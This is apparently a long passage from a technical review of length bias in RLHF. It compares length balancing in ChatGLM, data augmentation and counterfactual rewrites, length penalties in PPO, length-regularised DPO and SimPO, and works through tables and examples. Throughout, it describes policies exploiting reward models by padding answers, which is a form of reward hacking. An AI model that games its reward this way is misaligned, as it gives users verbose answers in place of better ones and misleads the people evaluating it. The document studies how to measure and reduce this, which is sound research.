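Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that suggests this concern is real. They trained a standard reward model on a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs in which the preferred text was shorter on average (623 tokens versus 707, including the prompt). The model's scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models.

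The figures don't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that the Bradley-Terry objective itself tends to learn "longer is better". If length were the only feature, a dataset whose winning answers were shorter on average would push the length weight down at the start of training, so the correlation between length and reward probably has another cause. The model may have rewarded features that go with length, or inherited associations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the finished chat model it started from. The correlation also appears to pool answers to different prompts, so it may partly reflect which prompts need long answers. Even the shorter average for winning answers doesn't show that shorter answers usually won, because a few very long losing answers could produce that difference.

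Still, the result suggests that checking the lengths in the training data is not enough. The finished reward model's scores need to be tested separately for length bias.

### When the longer answer deserved to win

Balancing can also introduce a bias against length. The earlier example of complete and incomplete answers can be scaled up to 300 pairs, each with a gap of 100 tokens. In 60 pairs, only the longer answer is complete, and the longer answer wins half of the other 240. Before balancing, the longer answer therefore wins 180 times and loses 120 times, but a reward model that recognises completeness learns no length bonus.

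To balance the bucket, developers discard 60 of the longer answer's 180 wins at random. On average, this removes 20 pairs in which only the longer answer was complete and 40 in which the answers were equally good. Among the equally good pairs that remain, the longer answer wins 80 times and loses 120. A reward model that recognises completeness will now learn to deduct about 0.004 per token, although no annotator preferred shorter answers.

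Whether this happens depends on why the longer answers won. Removing the surplus corrects the labels if annotators were choosing padding, but distorts them if the longer answers were better and the reward model can detect that. A weak reward model that can't detect completeness would learn neither a bonus nor a deduction for length, but it would lose a crude signal that was right more often than not. The method can't distinguish these cases because it uses only token counts and labels.

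In the maths test by Fein and colleagues, the newer reward models scored correct answers lower when the answers were padded, which shows that reward models can learn a bias against length. Nothing suggests that bucket-based length balancing caused the bias in those models.

### Unreported details and an earlier version

Anyone reproducing ChatGLM's method has to guess at several choices. Hou and colleagues don't report the bucket widths, although they note that the method's effectiveness depends on them. They say they balanced the number of examples, but not whether they did so by discarding pairs or duplicating them.

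The paper also doesn't report how many pairs remained after balancing. It gives a figure of 221,866 pairs for the reward model's training data, but it's unclear whether that is the count before or after balancing. Also missing is the original share of pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, which determines how much data balancing discards. If the longer answer had been preferred in 60% of the pairs in every bucket, balancing would have kept 80% of the data, or about 177,000 pairs if 221,866 is the count before balancing. At 75%, it would have kept only half.

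Singhal and colleagues used a closely related method in October 2023, six months before the ChatGLM paper. They grouped length differences into bins of 10 and made the distribution symmetric. For example, if the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they randomly discarded pairs from the larger group until the two groups were the same size. They kept the sign of the difference and matched each bin with its mirror image, whereas Hou and colleagues dropped the sign and balanced the pairs within each bucket. The two procedures are equivalent if they use the same bin edges.

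Hou and colleagues cite the earlier paper for the existence of length bias, but not for the remedy. The two teams may well have arrived at the remedy independently, since it is a fairly natural thing to try. The earlier version is more useful to readers because it specifies both the bin width and how to remove the surplus.

A fixed bin width of 10 tokens is relatively wider on datasets with shorter answers. It is about 4% of the average answer on Stack (236 tokens) and 22% on RLCD (45 tokens). ChatGLM's answers were closer in length to Stack's, so 10-token bins would have been fairly narrow relative to them.

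### A penalty on the size of scores

Two other parts of ChatGLM's training are easy to mistake for further corrections of length bias. One addresses unstable reward-model training. Hou and colleagues saw the distribution of scores fluctuate widely, and added this term to the loss:

$$r(x,y_w)^2 + r(x,y_l)^2$$

It pulls both rewards towards zero. One can rewrite it as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

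The sum term fixes the overall level of the rewards for a prompt, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. The difference term shrinks the gap between the winner's reward and the loser's. For rewards of 3 and 1, the total penalty is 10. If both rewards drop by 2, to 1 and −1, the gap stays the same and the penalty falls to 2.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses a related penalty, $(r_w + r_l)^2$, for a reward model that grades mathematical reasoning. In the same example, this penalty falls from 16 to 0 because it depends only on the overall level of the two rewards, not on the gap between them.

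Neither version targets length. The ChatGLM penalty shrinks large gaps between rewards whether they come from padding or from accuracy. This may limit how much a policy can gain from padding relative to the KL penalty, but it also limits the gain from better content.

The penalty could still make the reward model look less biased. It pulls the rewards for every prompt towards the same level, which can weaken the correlation between reward and length pooled across prompts, even if the model favours longer answers to the same prompt as strongly as before.

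### Subtracting the reward of a reference answer

The other measure applies during PPO. Before training starts, the team generates one reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ for each prompt. PPO then uses the difference

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$$

in place of the raw reward, with the usual KL penalty. Hou and colleagues introduced this because raw rewards varied greatly between tasks and prompts, so that a high reward didn't reliably indicate a good answer. At the start of training, the policy's answers resemble the reference answers and the difference is close to zero, which helps to keep training stable.

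ChatGLM-RLHF acknowledges that work on the reward model had not entirely eliminated biases such as length bias, then presents subtracting the reference answer's reward as a way to reduce reward bias. It also lists length among the reasons why rewards vary between prompts. However, the subtraction can't remove any remaining length bias between answers to the same prompt.

In the boiling-point example, the short answer scored 1.1 and the padded one 1.9. If the reference answer scores 1.0, the new rewards are 0.1 and 0.9. If the reference answer is padded and scores 1.9, the new rewards are −0.8 and 0. The padded answer is ahead by 0.8 in both cases because subtracting the reference score shifts the rewards of all answers to a prompt by the same amount.

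The subtraction matters when someone compares answers to different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to select the top 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. When they first subtracted the average reward of several reference answers to each prompt, the selected answers were less helpful by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, because the subtraction removed real differences in quality between prompts. PPO doesn't select answers across prompts this way, so this result isn't a reason to avoid using a reference answer there.

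Hou and colleagues compared PPO with and without subtracting the reference answer's reward. The reward improved similarly in both runs, but the policies drifted from the SFT model by different amounts. The subtraction can therefore affect training even though it doesn't change which answer to a prompt has the highest reward.

Any length bias left in the reward model can also affect which data the policy is trained on. Before PPO, the team sampled several answers to each prompt and dropped the prompts whose rewards hardly varied. If the reward model still scores longer answers higher, a prompt can pass this filter just because its answers differ in length. For DPO, the team used the reward model to build new preference pairs from answers with different scores. Even if the original pairs were well balanced, the preferred answers in the new pairs could again tend to be longer, and Hou and colleagues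 don't report balancing these pairs by length.

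## Did length balancing work, at Zhipu and in other tests?

Hou and colleagues never compared a reward model trained on balanced data with one trained on the original data. They report figures only for the finished reward models and policies, so their results can't show how much balancing helped ChatGLM. They do list removing bias from the reward model among the project's lessons, and call it "an efficient and powerful approach". Singhal and colleagues came closest to a controlled test when they balanced three smaller datasets with nearly the same procedure.

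### ChatGLM before and after preference training

The table shows the average answer length, in tokens, for both sizes of ChatGLM.

| | 6 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 255.3 | 305.6 |
| After DPO | 427.5 | 410.9 |
| After PPO | 237.4 | 379.6 |

For the larger model, DPO increased the average response length by 34.5% over SFT, and PPO increased it by 24.2%. Hou and colleagues print 32.6% and 22.9% beside the same figures, a discrepancy too small to matter much. Their percentages would be roughly right if the SFT average were about 309 tokens, so they may come from an earlier version of the table.

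The results for the smaller model contain a more serious inconsistency. Hou and colleagues write that all their trained models gave longer answers than the SFT model, but in their table the 6B PPO policy's answers are 7% shorter. Either they overlooked this policy when they wrote that sentence or the table contains a misprint.

Quality improved on two tests. The first, AlignBench, has 683 open-ended questions in Chinese. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and scores it from 1 to 10. The 32B model's average rose from 6.37 to 6.68 with DPO and 6.75 with PPO, and the 6B model's rose from 4.58 to 4.80 and 4.90, respectively. In the second, people compared the 32B PPO model with the SFT model on 400 instructions. The PPO model won 30% of the comparisons, tied 55% and lost 15%. Zhipu told the evaluators to be generous with ties, so a win was supposed to mean a clear advantage.

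Most of the improvement was on tasks that involve writing. With PPO, the 32B model's AlignBench score rose from 7.13 to 8.18 on open questions and from 7.45 to 7.92 on writing, while its mathematics score fell from 5.87 to 5.85. The human evaluators preferred PPO to the SFT model by 40% to 8% on creative writing, but only by 16% to 14% on mathematics. Hou and colleagues suggest that human preferences depend more on style and formatting than on deep reasoning, so the reward model is better suited to creative tasks.

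Length could also explain part of this pattern. Hou and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, and concede that the gains in creative writing "might be partly attributed to the increased response lengths". The human evaluation doesn't rule this out, because the team balanced the data on the grounds that people also prefer longer answers. They give only overall average lengths, so we can't check whether the creative writing answers grew most.

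### What follows without a control

The 32B policies' longer answers are consistent with Hou and colleagues' admission that biases "could not be entirely eliminated", but they don't prove that a length bias remained. The SFT model's answers may have been too short, or the policies' answers might have grown much more without balancing.

ChatGLM's answers grew by 24% under PPO, while Singhal and colleagues, using unbalanced data, saw growth of 130% on WebGPT and 59% on RLCD. We can learn very little about balancing from this difference, because their SFT models started from answers of 100 and 59 tokens, and ChatGLM's from 306. The languages, prompts, model sizes and training settings differed too.

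If the table is right, the most encouraging result is the 6B PPO policy, whose answers got slightly shorter while their AlignBench score went up. Training against a reward model with a large length bonus should have made the answers longer. This suggests that the bonus wasn't large, at least for answers like these, but it might have been small even before balancing. At both sizes, PPO's answers were also shorter than DPO's and scored slightly higher, so GPT-4 wasn't grading on length alone.

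The reward models' accuracy is harder to interpret. On held-out pairs with carefully checked human labels, the 32B reward model agreed with people 65% of the time and the 6B one 59%. Meta's reward models for Llama 2 reached 61% to 64% on different data. Hou and colleagues don't say how often the longer answer won in their test pairs. If it won 60% of the time, always picking the longer answer would have beaten the 6B reward model.

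The reward models' accuracy on the training pairs was 68% and 64%. If Zhipu measured this after balancing, the difference in length alone would have predicted only about half of the labels, so the models must have learned or memorised something else. They could still have used length as well.

### Singhal and colleagues' balanced data

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on the original and balanced versions of WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out pairs and, using eight answers per prompt, the correlation between reward and length within each prompt.

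| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation, original | Correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT and Stack, balancing turned the positive correlation slightly negative. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points on all three datasets.

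After balancing, the WebGPT reward model was barely usable. Its accuracy was 52.6% on about 1,600 held-out pairs, where the standard error is around 1.2 points, so it was only about two standard errors better than guessing. The Stack reward model did much better, predicting 61.9% of the labels with almost no correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models can learn features independent of length.

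### Why accuracy fell

Singhal and colleagues tested all their reward models on the same held-out pairs, which kept the original bias towards longer answers. A model that no longer uses length therefore loses the accuracy it could have gained from that bias.

Suppose a reward model recognises the better answer in 30 of 100 test pairs and can judge the other 70 only by length (the numbers are invented). If the longer answer is better in 60% of those 70, the model gets 30 + 42 = 72 pairs right by picking the longer one. If it stops using length and guesses instead, it gets about 30 + 35 = 65 right. Its accuracy drops by 7 points, although it recognises good answers as well as before.

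Such a drop is a real loss only if the longer answers were better in ways that the model couldn't otherwise detect.

Balancing also reduces the amount of training data. The share of pairs in which the longer answer won implies that balancing removed at least about 11% of the WebGPT pairs, 19% of Stack and 26% of RLCD. WebGPT probably lost the smallest share, yet its accuracy fell the most. This suggests that the drop came mainly from losing the length cue rather than from losing data. A reward model trained on a random subset of the same size would have separated the two effects, but Singhal and colleagues don't report one.

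### Why the correlation survived on RLCD

Balancing changes only the training pairs, but the correlation is calculated from other answers, which the SFT model wrote. A reward model can give the longer ones higher scores even if it doesn't reward length itself.

For example, suppose a reward model has learned to score answers by the number of useful suggestions they contain. In its balanced training pairs, some long answers ramble and contain no suggestions, so length doesn't predict the winner. The SFT model's answers rarely ramble. Its three answers to one prompt contain one suggestion in 40 tokens, two in 60 and three in 80. Reward and length therefore have a correlation of exactly 1, even though padding an answer wouldn't raise its reward.

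RLCD may be a case of this. Its reward model still reached 73.1% accuracy after balancing, well above the 63.1% achieved by always picking the longer answer on the original data. The model had clearly learned to reward some quality other than length, and longer answers may often have that quality.

Other explanations are less favourable. Bins 10 tokens wide are rather coarse for answers that average 45 tokens, and balancing the length gap between two answers still lets a reward model learn that very short answers tend to lose. Singhal and colleagues lean towards the view that easily learned features such as length can dominate a reward model even when the data are balanced. Deciding between these explanations would require padding the RLCD answers without changing their content and checking whether the reward rises.

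### Policies trained with the balanced reward models

Singhal and colleagues then ran PPO with these reward models and had LLM judges compare each policy with the standard policy, which was trained on the original reward. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

Of these tests, balancing worked best on Stack. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model and 257 for standard PPO, and they won 57% of the comparisons with standard PPO. The judges may favour longer answers, which would make a win for such short ones more convincing.

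However, the standard policy may have been easy to beat. The experiment capped answers at 256 tokens, and the standard policy's answers averaged 257, so nearly all of them hit the cap. Many were probably cut off, and LLM judges strongly prefer complete answers to truncated ones. The 57% win rate may therefore partly reflect complete answers rather than better content. But the SFT model's answers were also shorter than the standard policy's and won only 42% of the time, so stopping earlier was not enough by itself.

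On RLCD, the policy trained with the balanced reward model averaged 82 tokens, between the SFT model's 59 and standard PPO's 94. It won 44% of comparisons with standard PPO, while the SFT model won 37%, so training with the balanced reward model still helped, but less than training with the original one. The judges' preference for longer answers may have lowered its win rate.

Singhal and colleagues give no result for WebGPT. In a related table, they also omit results for runs in which the reward failed to rise during training. The reward probably failed to rise here too, since a reward model with 52.6% accuracy gives a policy very little to learn from.

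Balancing made answers shorter and apparently better on Stack, and somewhat shorter but worse on RLCD. The WebGPT run probably failed. ChatGLM's data don't closely resemble any of these datasets. They are larger, mostly Chinese, and have human labels for a wide range of tasks. WebGPT also has human labels, but only about 20,000 pairs, so a failure there doesn't imply that balancing would fail on more than ten times as much data. The results on Stack and WebGPT suggest that a reward model needs something else to learn once length no longer helps.

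### Adding answers to the wrong question

Developers can add new pairs instead of deleting existing ones. Singhal and colleagues paired a prompt's *losing* answer with a randomly chosen *winning* answer to a different prompt. They labeled the originally losing answer as better because it at least addressed the question. These extra pairs amounted to 25% of the original data.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Correlation | Policy's answer length (tokens) | Wins against standard PPO |
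|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

The correlation fell on all three datasets without any loss of accuracy, which balancing did not achieve on any of them. On WebGPT, the resulting policy's answers were 40% shorter than standard PPO's and did about as well with the judges.

Singhal and colleagues didn't design the augmentation to counter length bias, but there is a simple reason why it might. If winners are on average $g$ tokens longer than losers in the original data, then in the new pairs the preferred answer is on average $g$ tokens *shorter*, because a former loser beats a former winner. With 25% extra pairs, the average gap between winner and loser becomes

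$$\frac{g - 0.25\,g}{1.25} = 0.6\,g$$

The push towards longer answers is therefore 40% weaker at the start of training. This effect probably doesn't last, because the model can easily spot an answer to the wrong question, and pairs it already predicts well have little further influence. In their analysis of WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues found that the new pairs clustered among those the model predicted correctly and with confidence. The more lasting benefit may be that the model learns to check whether an answer fits its prompt.

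A lower correlation didn't reliably produce shorter answers, though. On RLCD the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43, yet the policy's answers averaged 112 tokens, compared with 94 for standard PPO. The correlation was measured on answers from the SFT model, and PPO soon moves away from those. On Stack the answers were again at the length cap, so their length can't show whether balancing had an effect. They still won 58% of the comparisons with standard PPO, whose answers were equally long, so the gain must come from better content.

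The earlier retraining on only the low-confidence half of the data did worse. Its policies won 44% of comparisons with standard PPO on WebGPT, 44% on Stack and 50% on RLCD. Their outputs averaged 141, 244 and 97 tokens, respectively.

### Rewriting answers at a different length

Balancing and random pairing both use existing answers, in which length and content vary together. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, tried to separate the two by writing new answers. Their method, counterfactual data augmentation, starts from the question of how a reward would change if the same content took fewer words.

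They took 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer answer had won, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding or deleting filler. Others kept roughly the same length but made the content worse, for example by removing details. This produced about 945,000 new pairs. A classifier then checked whether the rewrites had preserved the meaning where they should, and removed only about 1% of them.

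Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. The researchers rewrite A to B's length in different ways and compare each rewrite with B. If the reward model now prefers B, they count a flip and conclude that A had been ahead because of its length. They flagged a pair as biased when more than half of its rewrites caused flips, which happened for 47% of the pairs.

Each flagged pair supplied two kinds of training example. In one, B beats the shortened A. In the other, the original A beats an equally long version with worse content. After removing duplicates, Kim and colleagues had 412,286 examples.

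The two answers in each example are about equally long, so the examples have little effect on the length weight. Bucket-based length balancing keeps pairs of very different lengths and relies on their opposite effects cancelling out. The rewriting approach is also meant to distinguish padding from content, which token counts can't do. But it's much more expensive, and it depends on GPT-4o-mini shortening answers without losing anything of value. The label that B is better than the shortened A comes from a reward model reversing its preference, not from a person.

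Kim and colleagues tested their reward models on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. They kept only pairs in which people had preferred the much shorter answer. The original reward model agreed with people on 24.9% of these pairs, and the retrained one on 49.3%. The original model's strong length bias therefore shrank, but choosing at random would score 50%, so the result doesn't show that the retrained model was good at recognising better answers.

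The results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, raise the same doubt. Average accuracy on the first version of the benchmark rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1% on ordinary chat, but rose from 33.4% to 52.9% on safety and from 42.0% to 49.5% on reasoning. Kim and colleagues describe these results as more balanced across categories. But all four categories ended up within three points of 50%, which would also be expected if the model had lost its old preferences without learning many new ones.

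The policies look better than these accuracies would suggest. Kim and colleagues used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model with each reward model and compared the results with Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Reward model used in PPO | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.45% | 18.97% | 2,048 |
| Retrained on rewrites | 32.55% | 37.18% | 1,118 |

The answers became 45% shorter and still won slightly more often in the ordinary comparison, which doesn't adjust for length. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result at equal length, nearly doubled. Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a policy trained with another reward model designed to resist length bias wrote equally short answers, averaging 1,026, and won only 11.34% of the time.

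It's unclear how a reward model that performs near chance on RewardBench could have produced this policy. Perhaps it is better at comparing several answers from one small model than at judging the benchmark's pairs. Removing a strong length bonus may also have been enough to stop PPO from padding the answers. Kim and colleagues didn't test length balancing on the same data, so their figures don't show whether it works better or worse than their method.

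### Zhipu's later models

Zhipu continued to train reward models on human comparisons. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes how annotators compared answers on several criteria, including instruction following, safety and factual correctness. The developers combined the resulting reward model with grades from language models and with automatic rules, expecting the sources to make up for each other's weaknesses. The paper's account of post-training doesn't mention balancing the preference pairs by length.

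The term "length bias" does occur there, but it refers to answer length affecting how much each token counts in training, not to a reward model favouring longer answers. When training a model to write code, developers can average the loss within each answer first, so that a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer. Or they can average over all tokens at once, so that every token counts equally. The GLM-4.5 team chose the second option and found that it sped up training and reduced this imbalance.

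Verbosity was still a concern in *GLM-5* (2026), where Zhipu and Tsinghua describe training the model on chat examples in a more "logical and concise" style than GLM-4.5's. They also added answers by expert human writers to the reinforcement learning stage, because training only on a model's own answers tends to produce text that is "verbose, formulaic" or lacking in nuance.

The reward came from fixed rules, outcome reward models, and language models that write an evaluation or give a score. The GLM-5 team considers outcome reward models efficient but more prone to reward hacking through superficial patterns, and the evaluating language models more robust but noisier. Length is an obvious example of such a pattern, though the team doesn't name it in this context.

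Their description of the reward system doesn't mention length balancing either. Zhipu may have dropped the method, or may still use it as a routine data preparation step that seemed too minor to report. The developers now describe other ways of controlling verbosity, but they don't report measurements of how much each contributes.

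## What happens when longer answers are penalised during training?

Answers usually get shorter and often somewhat worse, and in some experiments the policy stops improving. A length penalty changes only the reward that the policy receives, not the preference data or the reward model, so developers can use one even when they can't retrain the reward model.

### Two ways to charge for length

During PPO, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward $R$ with

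$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) + \left(1 - \frac{\text{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is a moving average of the standard deviation of the rewards in each training batch. The paper describes $N$ as a maximum length, but the team set it to roughly the average length of the SFT model's answers: 50 tokens on RLCD, 100 on WebGPT and 200 on Stack. The reward therefore stays the same for an answer of $N$ tokens, rises for a shorter one and falls for a longer one. On RLCD, answers averaged 94 tokens under ordinary PPO, and an answer of that length would lose $0.88\sigma$.

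Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tested a simpler version with a fixed charge $\alpha$ for every token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\text{len}(y)$$

The two formulas are similar. The first gives every answer the same bonus of $\sigma$, which cancels when answers are compared, leaving a penalty of $\sigma/N$ per token. Unlike the penalty in the second formula, this one scales with the spread of the rewards, so it stays in proportion whether a reward model's scores range from 0 to 1 or from −20 to 20. This scaling matters less within a single training run, where Singhal and colleagues found that $\sigma$ stayed fairly constant.

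Chen and colleagues object that the spread of the rewards is not enough to set the penalty, because it doesn't measure how strongly they depend on length. To remove the correlation between reward and length, the charge would have to be

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{Cov}(r, \text{len})}{\text{Var}(\text{len})} = \rho\,\frac{s_r}{s_{\text{len}}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $s_r$ and $s_{\text{len}}$ are the standard deviations of reward and length. Suppose these are 1 point and 40 tokens, and $N$ is 100 (invented numbers). The first formula then charges 0.010 per token whatever the correlation is. A correlation of 0.72 would require 0.018, and one of 0.1 only 0.0025. The covariance also shifts as the policy changes, so Chen and colleagues made $\alpha$ a constant for developers to tune by trial and error.

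### When the better answer needs more words

If the reward were exactly $q + w\,\ell$, as in the simple model of how length bias is learned, a length penalty with $\alpha = w$ would cancel the length bonus and leave only $q$. But a reward model may already score some long answers correctly, and the penalty lowers their scores too.

Suppose a user asks how to change a tyre. One answer is 100 tokens long and omits loosening the nuts before raising the car. Another is 250 tokens long and covers every step. The reward model correctly scores the complete answer higher, at 2.0 against 1.6 (invented scores). A penalty of 0.004 per token subtracts 1.0 from the complete answer's score and 0.4 from the other's, so the incomplete answer now scores higher, at 1.2 against 1.0. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, the reward multiplies the odds of the complete answer over the incomplete one in the ideal policy by about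 7.4 without the penalty and 0.37 with it.

Any penalty below about 0.0027 per token would keep these two answers in the right order. But the padded answer about boiling water scored 0.8 more than the short one. If the padding added 80 tokens, the penalty would have to exceed 0.01 per token to put the short answer ahead, so no single value orders both pairs correctly. The $\sigma/N$ penalty has the same problem because it doesn't vary between prompts in a batch.

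### Tests with PPO

Singhal and colleagues tried the penalty and several other changes to PPO, leaving the reward models unmodified. The table gives each policy's average answer length in tokens and its win rate against ordinary PPO, as judged by LLMs. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

| Change to PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 257 | 94 |
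| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, won 44% |
| Long answers left out | 127, won 48% | failed | failed |
| KL penalty three times as strong | 120, won 45% | 250, won 45% | 97, won 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, won 49% | 249, won 46% | 82, won 41% |

On RLCD, the length penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72. The resulting policy lost more often than it won against ordinary PPO, but it still did better than the SFT model had. Its win rate was the same as with the length-balanced reward model. The reward model's average score rose by 0.8 points, compared with 1.1 under ordinary PPO.

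The failure on WebGPT is easy to understand because nearly all of ordinary PPO's reward gain there had come from length, so penalising length left the policy almost nothing to gain. The failure on Stack is harder to explain, because more than half of the gain there had come at equal length and balancing had worked well. Variants such as a penalty that starts only above a certain length failed similarly, and stricter versions generally made training harder.

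A blunter penalty is to leave long answers out of training. "A Long Way to Go" replaced any answer more than 24 tokens longer than the SFT model's average with another from the same batch, so that no update could encourage the long answer. This worked only on the WebGPT dataset.

Chen and colleagues had more success with their fixed penalty. They trained policies with many combinations of settings and had an LLM judge compare them with the SFT model. They then looked at the best score achieved at each average answer length, so that a method wouldn't look better merely because its answers were longer. The penalty improved those scores with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler training algorithm, but by less than their reward model with separate heads for length and quality. So a penalty doesn't have to disrupt training, but it seems to need tuning for each setting.

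### Indirect brakes

A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the SFT model, whose answers are shorter, but it also limits changes that would improve the content. In the table, it lowered the win rate on all three datasets, and on RLCD it didn't shorten the answers. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a strong KL penalty prevented excessive length but lowered the judges' scores.

Reward scaling subtracts a running average from the reward and divides the result by the running standard deviation $\sigma$. The subtraction doesn't change which answer scores higher. The division is equivalent to changing the strength of the KL penalty, since maximising $R/\sigma - \beta\,\text{KL}$ leads to the same policy as maximising $R - \beta\sigma\,\text{KL}$. Reward scaling therefore strengthens the KL penalty when $\sigma$ is above 1 and weakens it when $\sigma$ is below 1. It did best on WebGPT,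 where it cut the answers from 230 tokens to 128 and the judges found no significant difference from ordinary PPO.

Reward clipping limits every reward to the range from $-c$ to $c$. With $c = 1$, the short and padded answers about boiling water, which scored 1.1 and 1.9, would both get 1, so padding would not increase the reward. An excellent answer that scored 3 would also get 1. Chen and colleagues found that a suitable limit improved PPO when its answers were about as long as the SFT model's, while a limit of 1 could keep ReMax from learning effectively. Another kind of clipping, already built into PPO, limits how far one update can raise the probability of an answer. Tightening it improved the best scores by around 2.5 points when reward clipping was off. When both were used, the best setting was harder to find.

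None of these measures distinguishes padding from useful content. Singhal and colleagues found that length accounted for a similar share of the reward gain under all their changes to PPO, even where the answers became much shorter. The changes reduced how much reward the policies gained from length, but didn't lead them to improve content instead.

### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore worked out what its loss would be if the policy's goal included a charge of $\alpha$ per token. The ideal policy under that goal is

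$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha\,\text{len}(y))/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \alpha\,\text{len}(y) + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss produces length-regularised DPO:

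$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\,\text{len}(y_w) - \alpha\,\text{len}(y_l)\right)$$

The term $\alpha\,\text{len}(y_w)$ penalises length even though it has a plus sign. It raises the probability that the loss assigns to wins by longer answers, so the policy learns less from them. Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser. Before training has changed the policy, the loss assigns that win a probability of 73%, and the pair has an influence of 0.27 on the policy instead of the usual 0.5. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the influence is 0.73, which is 2.7 times as large.

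Park and colleagues tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's HH data and a dataset of Reddit post summaries. In both datasets, preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones (on average 79.6 against 75.7 in HH), but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The length term kept answers much closer to the SFT model's length.

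GPT-4 then compared the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the data. Adding the length term raised the win rate slightly on HH and lowered it slightly on the summaries, and neither change was statistically significant. The paper's headline improvements, close to 20% on HH and 15% on the summaries, are relative to ordinary DPO with a much stronger KL penalty, which produced equally short answers. This is good evidence that a length term limits length better than a strong KL penalty does, but it doesn't establish that the term makes answers better than ordinary DPO does.

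One longer run on HH looks more favourable to the length term. Ordinary DPO's answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked at that point. With the length term, the win rate kept rising over two epochs and ended higher, with answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns to exploit length and then fails to learn subtler features.

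Length also explained 30% to 46% of the variation in DPO's implicit reward on the policies' own answers, even in models trained with the length term, although there was little or no such link on the original data. Part of this link is unavoidable because the implicit reward adds up $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the tokens, and in answers that the policy itself wrote, each token contributes a positive amount on average. Longer answers would therefore tend to have a larger sum even if training had taught the policy nothing about length.

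The term also works only on a property that developers can name and measure. Park and colleagues caution that it may not stop a model from exploiting other properties. In one experiment, a length penalty made a model overconfident.

### Averaging over tokens

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the implicit reward itself. Their method drops the SFT model from the loss and scores an answer by its average log probability per token:

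$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{\text{len}(y)} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The loss also requires the winner to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Averaging the log probability over an answer's tokens prevents a problem that would arise if one dropped the SFT model and used the total log probability, but it doesn't penalise longer answers. Each token lowers the total, so with an average of −0.5 per token, a 50-token answer has a total of −25 and a 100-token answer −50. If the longer answer is preferred, training has to overcome this gap of 25 by raising the probabilities of long answers, which encourages the policy to write them. The averages are equal, so there is no gap. Ordinary DPO already has some protection because it subtracts the SFT model's log probability, which falls with length in much the same way.

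When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the policy produced long, repetitive text. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a policy's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The length-controlled win rate on this benchmark fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for one policy and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another. Both policies then scored below those trained with ordinary DPO.

The same researchers also independently tested Park and colleagues' method, length-regularised DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates for four starting models.

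| Starting model | DPO | Length-regularised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

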